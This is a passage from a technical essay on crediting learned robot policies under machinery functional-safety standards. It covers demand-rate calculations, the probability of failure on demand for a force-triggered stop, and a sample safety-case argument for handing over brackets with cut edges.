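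By the same measure, a policy could earn a factor of ten if it acted safely in at least nine out of ten dangerous situations. Safe-Align, the preference method for household plans, falls short because about one in seven of its plans for hazard-prone tasks was still unsafe. The robot arm that Chen and colleagues trained with refusal demonstrations would pass easily on its five test tasks, where it completed two unsafe actions in 500 runs. But those results cover only the kinds of scene in its training, whereas an operator who has never seen a particular leak still knows that leaks are dangerous. HSE's figures are for people, and no standard extends them to learned policies.

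### What fewer demands are worth

The usual argument for limited credit is that a careful policy rarely needs the monitor. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a version of this argument from Erikk Cass of iMerit, which sells data services. Cass argues that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something has already gone wrong much earlier in its decision-making. He wants makers to show that their robots learn continuously from failures, which would also create work for companies like his.

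Cass is right that a demand (an occasion when the safety function has to act) often starts with a poor decision. How much safer the worker becomes when the policy makes fewer poor decisions depends on how often demands occur.

Suppose the force-triggered stop develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate λ of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a technician tests it once a year. An accident happens if a demand occurs after a hidden fault develops and before anyone finds it. If the arm presses too hard at every handover, the next demand comes within minutes of the fault. Almost every fault then leads to an accident, so the accident rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is the PFH of the stop. A policy that presses too hard half as often only postpones the accident by a few minutes.

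If demands are rare, the technician may find the fault first. Mary Ann Lundteigen, a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the formula for this case in her teaching material (Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*):

accident rate = demand rate × average probability of failure on demand

A hidden fault goes undetected for half the test interval on average, so the probability of failure on demand is 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2, or about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. One demand in ten years is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ demands per hour. Multiplying the two gives about 5 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, one-twentieth of the rate with frequent demands.

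If demands arrive at random at a rate D and the test interval is T, a single formula covers both cases and everything in between:

accident rate = λ × (1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT))

| How often the stop has to act | Accidents per hour | One accident in |
|---|---|---|
| At every handover, 75,000 times a year | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
| 10 times a year | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,270 years |
| Once a year | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,100 years |
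| Once in ten years | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 23,600 years |

Reducing a policy's demands from 75,000 a year to 10, a factor of 7,500, lowers the accident rate by only a tenth. A further hundredfold reduction, from 10 a year to one in ten years, lowers it by a factor of 19. Preference training therefore has almost no effect on the calculated accident rate until the policy already makes few demands.

Policies tested in simulation are far from that point. On the assumptions used earlier, a robot would break even the most relaxed limits in SafeVLA-Bench about three times an hour, or 6,000 times in a working year of 2,000 hours. If the robot pressed hard enough to trigger the stop in only one violation in a thousand, that would still be six demands on the stop a year.

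When demands on the stop are rare, testing it more often reduces risk as effectively as improving the policy, and usually costs less. With one demand a year and a monthly test, the accident rate is 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, slightly lower than with one demand in ten years and a yearly test. A technician can test the stop with a force gauge, so this reduction doesn't require any evidence about the policy's training.

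The demand rate is easy to measure because the safety controller can log every stop. If a fleet runs for three robot-years without a demand, we can be 95% confident that demands come less than once a year, and 100 robots would finish that test in 11 days. Showing that demands come less than once in ten years takes 30 robot-years without a demand, or about 263,000 hours. That is close to the 300,000 hours needed for the IEC 61508 ceiling of 10⁻⁵ per hour, because one demand in ten years is only slightly more frequent.

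Retraining restarts this count too. The policy can also be credited only with reducing demands that it causes. It largely determines how often the gripper presses on something, but a scanner that stops the arm when a person comes near has to act whenever the worker walks up to the bench. Training the policy would not bring demands on the scanner below one a year.

### Whether machinery standards accept low-demand reasoning

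Process engineers routinely use this reasoning. A shutdown valve in a refinery may have to act once in 20 years. IEC 61508 classes a function as low-demand if it is needed less than about once a year, and sets separate limits for such functions based on their probability of failure on demand.

The two machinery standards are written for frequent demands. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 excludes low-demand mode and refers readers to IEC 61508. The main body of IEC 62061 is intended for functions in high-demand or continuous mode. According to Phoenix Contact, which sells safety components, the committee left low-demand applications for a later amendment. IEC (2024) has since amended IEC 62061, so a maker should check the current consolidated text.

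The reasoning may still apply to machines. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Machine Safety* that functions built into the machine's own control system always count as continuous, while separate ones, such as an emergency stop, may be low-demand if workers rarely need them. The IEC technical report *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022) covers both modes, the choice between them and their relation to ISO 12100. A maker could therefore assess the bench robot's stop under IEC 61508 and defend the choice in the technical file. An assessor would probably ask what happens to the calculation when the factory changes the parts or retrains the policy.

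A maker can also credit the policy earlier, in the risk estimate, before anyone has specified a safety function. Lundteigen describes a common method that adds up scores for how often people are exposed, how probable the hazardous event is and how easily they can avoid harm. If the maker gives the event a low probability score because the policy is careful, the total falls, and the required level for the stop may fall too. An assessor should ask for the same evidence for that score as for a claimed failure rate, and should not accept a score that implies a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for an uncertified policy.

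None of these calculations helps when the robot offers the worker a bracket cut edge first. That hazard has no monitor, so every mistake by the policy can reach the worker. Credit for the policy matters most here, because halving its mistakes halves the injuries.

### Full credit through a safety case

Full credit means accepting the learned policy as the protection against a hazard, at whatever level of risk reduction its maker can justify. Supporters argue that the existing rules are poorly suited to machines controlled by learned policies. *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* (Hsu, 2026) points out that robot safety frameworks were designed for deterministic systems in controlled environments. At an event held by the automation society ISA (2024), a presenter described IEC 61508 as somewhat outdated and predicted that certification bodies would "require" technical specifications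 such as TS 22440. DIRA, a Danish robotics association, lists behavioural decision-making in robots among the uses of TS 22440.

The maker would write a safety case instead of using a fixed table of techniques. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use. Two documents describe how to write one for learned systems.

Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. In the first two of its six stages, developers establish which safety requirements the rest of the system places on the learned component, then turn these into measurable requirements. The other four stages cover data, training, verification on data not used in development, and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a template for the matching part of the argument,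 and developers return to an earlier stage if the results are poor. The delivery-vehicle study by Imrie and colleagues adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. AMLAS also depends on a complete hazard analysis.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole product and is mainly for vehicles without a human driver. It lists topics that the safety case has to address, from sensors and training data to maintenance and foreseeable misuse. It does not prescribe a design or a pass mark. The maker has to define what counts as acceptable, have an independent assessor examine the safety case, and, after release, track indicators that would reveal a false assumption.

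For the bench robot, the conventional part of the safety case would rely on the PL d stop for crushing and impact and give the policy no credit. For cut edges, the argument would have to include the policy. Suppose one handover in ten involves a bracket with a cut edge, or 3.75 an hour, and the integrator will tolerate one deep cut in 100,000 hours. Suppose also that cut-resistant gloves prevent 99 of every 100 cuts. The policy may then offer a cut edge once in 1,000 hours, which is once in 3,750 of these handovers. The argument could look like this:

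| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The robot hands over only 12 approved brackets with cut edges, and only to workers wearing the gloves | Parts list, a barcode check separate from the policy, site rules |
| 2. The gloves prevent 99 of 100 cuts | Tests of the gloves on these edges |
| 3. The policy offers a cut edge less than once in 3,750 handovers of these brackets | About 11,250 handovers to a dummy hand without one, in scenes chosen by a separate team |
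| 4. The policy has learned to keep the cut edge away from the hand, and not some other feature of the training clips | **Preference data:** comparisons for every bracket that differ only in which end faces the hand, rater agreement, and tests with altered colours, gloves and lighting |
| 5. The first four claims stay true in use | Frozen weights, a camera that records each bracket's orientation, and a rule for withdrawing the robot |

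At one handover a minute, a test rig would finish the testing for claim 3 in eight days, with no one near the arm. The test is short because the gloves and the parts list provide most of the protection. The failure rate claimed for the policy, 10⁻³ per hour, is also a hundred times higher than the lowest rate IEC 61508 allows for an ordinary control system.

Without the gloves, the policy would have to meet the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour by itself. Showing that it does would take about 1.1 million test handovers, or 11 weeks on ten rigs. A large manufacturer could manage this for one set of weights and 12 brackets. It would then be relying on a learned safety function, which adds the difficulties of Class III in TR 5469 and assessment by a notified body.

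Claim 4, the one that preference data has to support, is the weakest part of the argument. The comparisons show which end the raters wanted to face the hand, but not what the network used to make its choice. If the cut end was also the darker end in every clip, the policy may have learned to keep dark ends away from people, and a new batch of brackets with a different coating could reverse its behaviour. The altered scenes test for this more directly than the comparisons do. If claim 4 fails, the result for claim 3 applies only to brackets and scenes like those on the rig.

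Safety cases also have a poor record when their writers set out to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, largely because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe. A robot maker with thousands of pleasant handovers on video could easily make the same assumption. The assessor could pay a separate team to argue that the policy is unsafe, starting by looking for a bracket that it offers the wrong way round.
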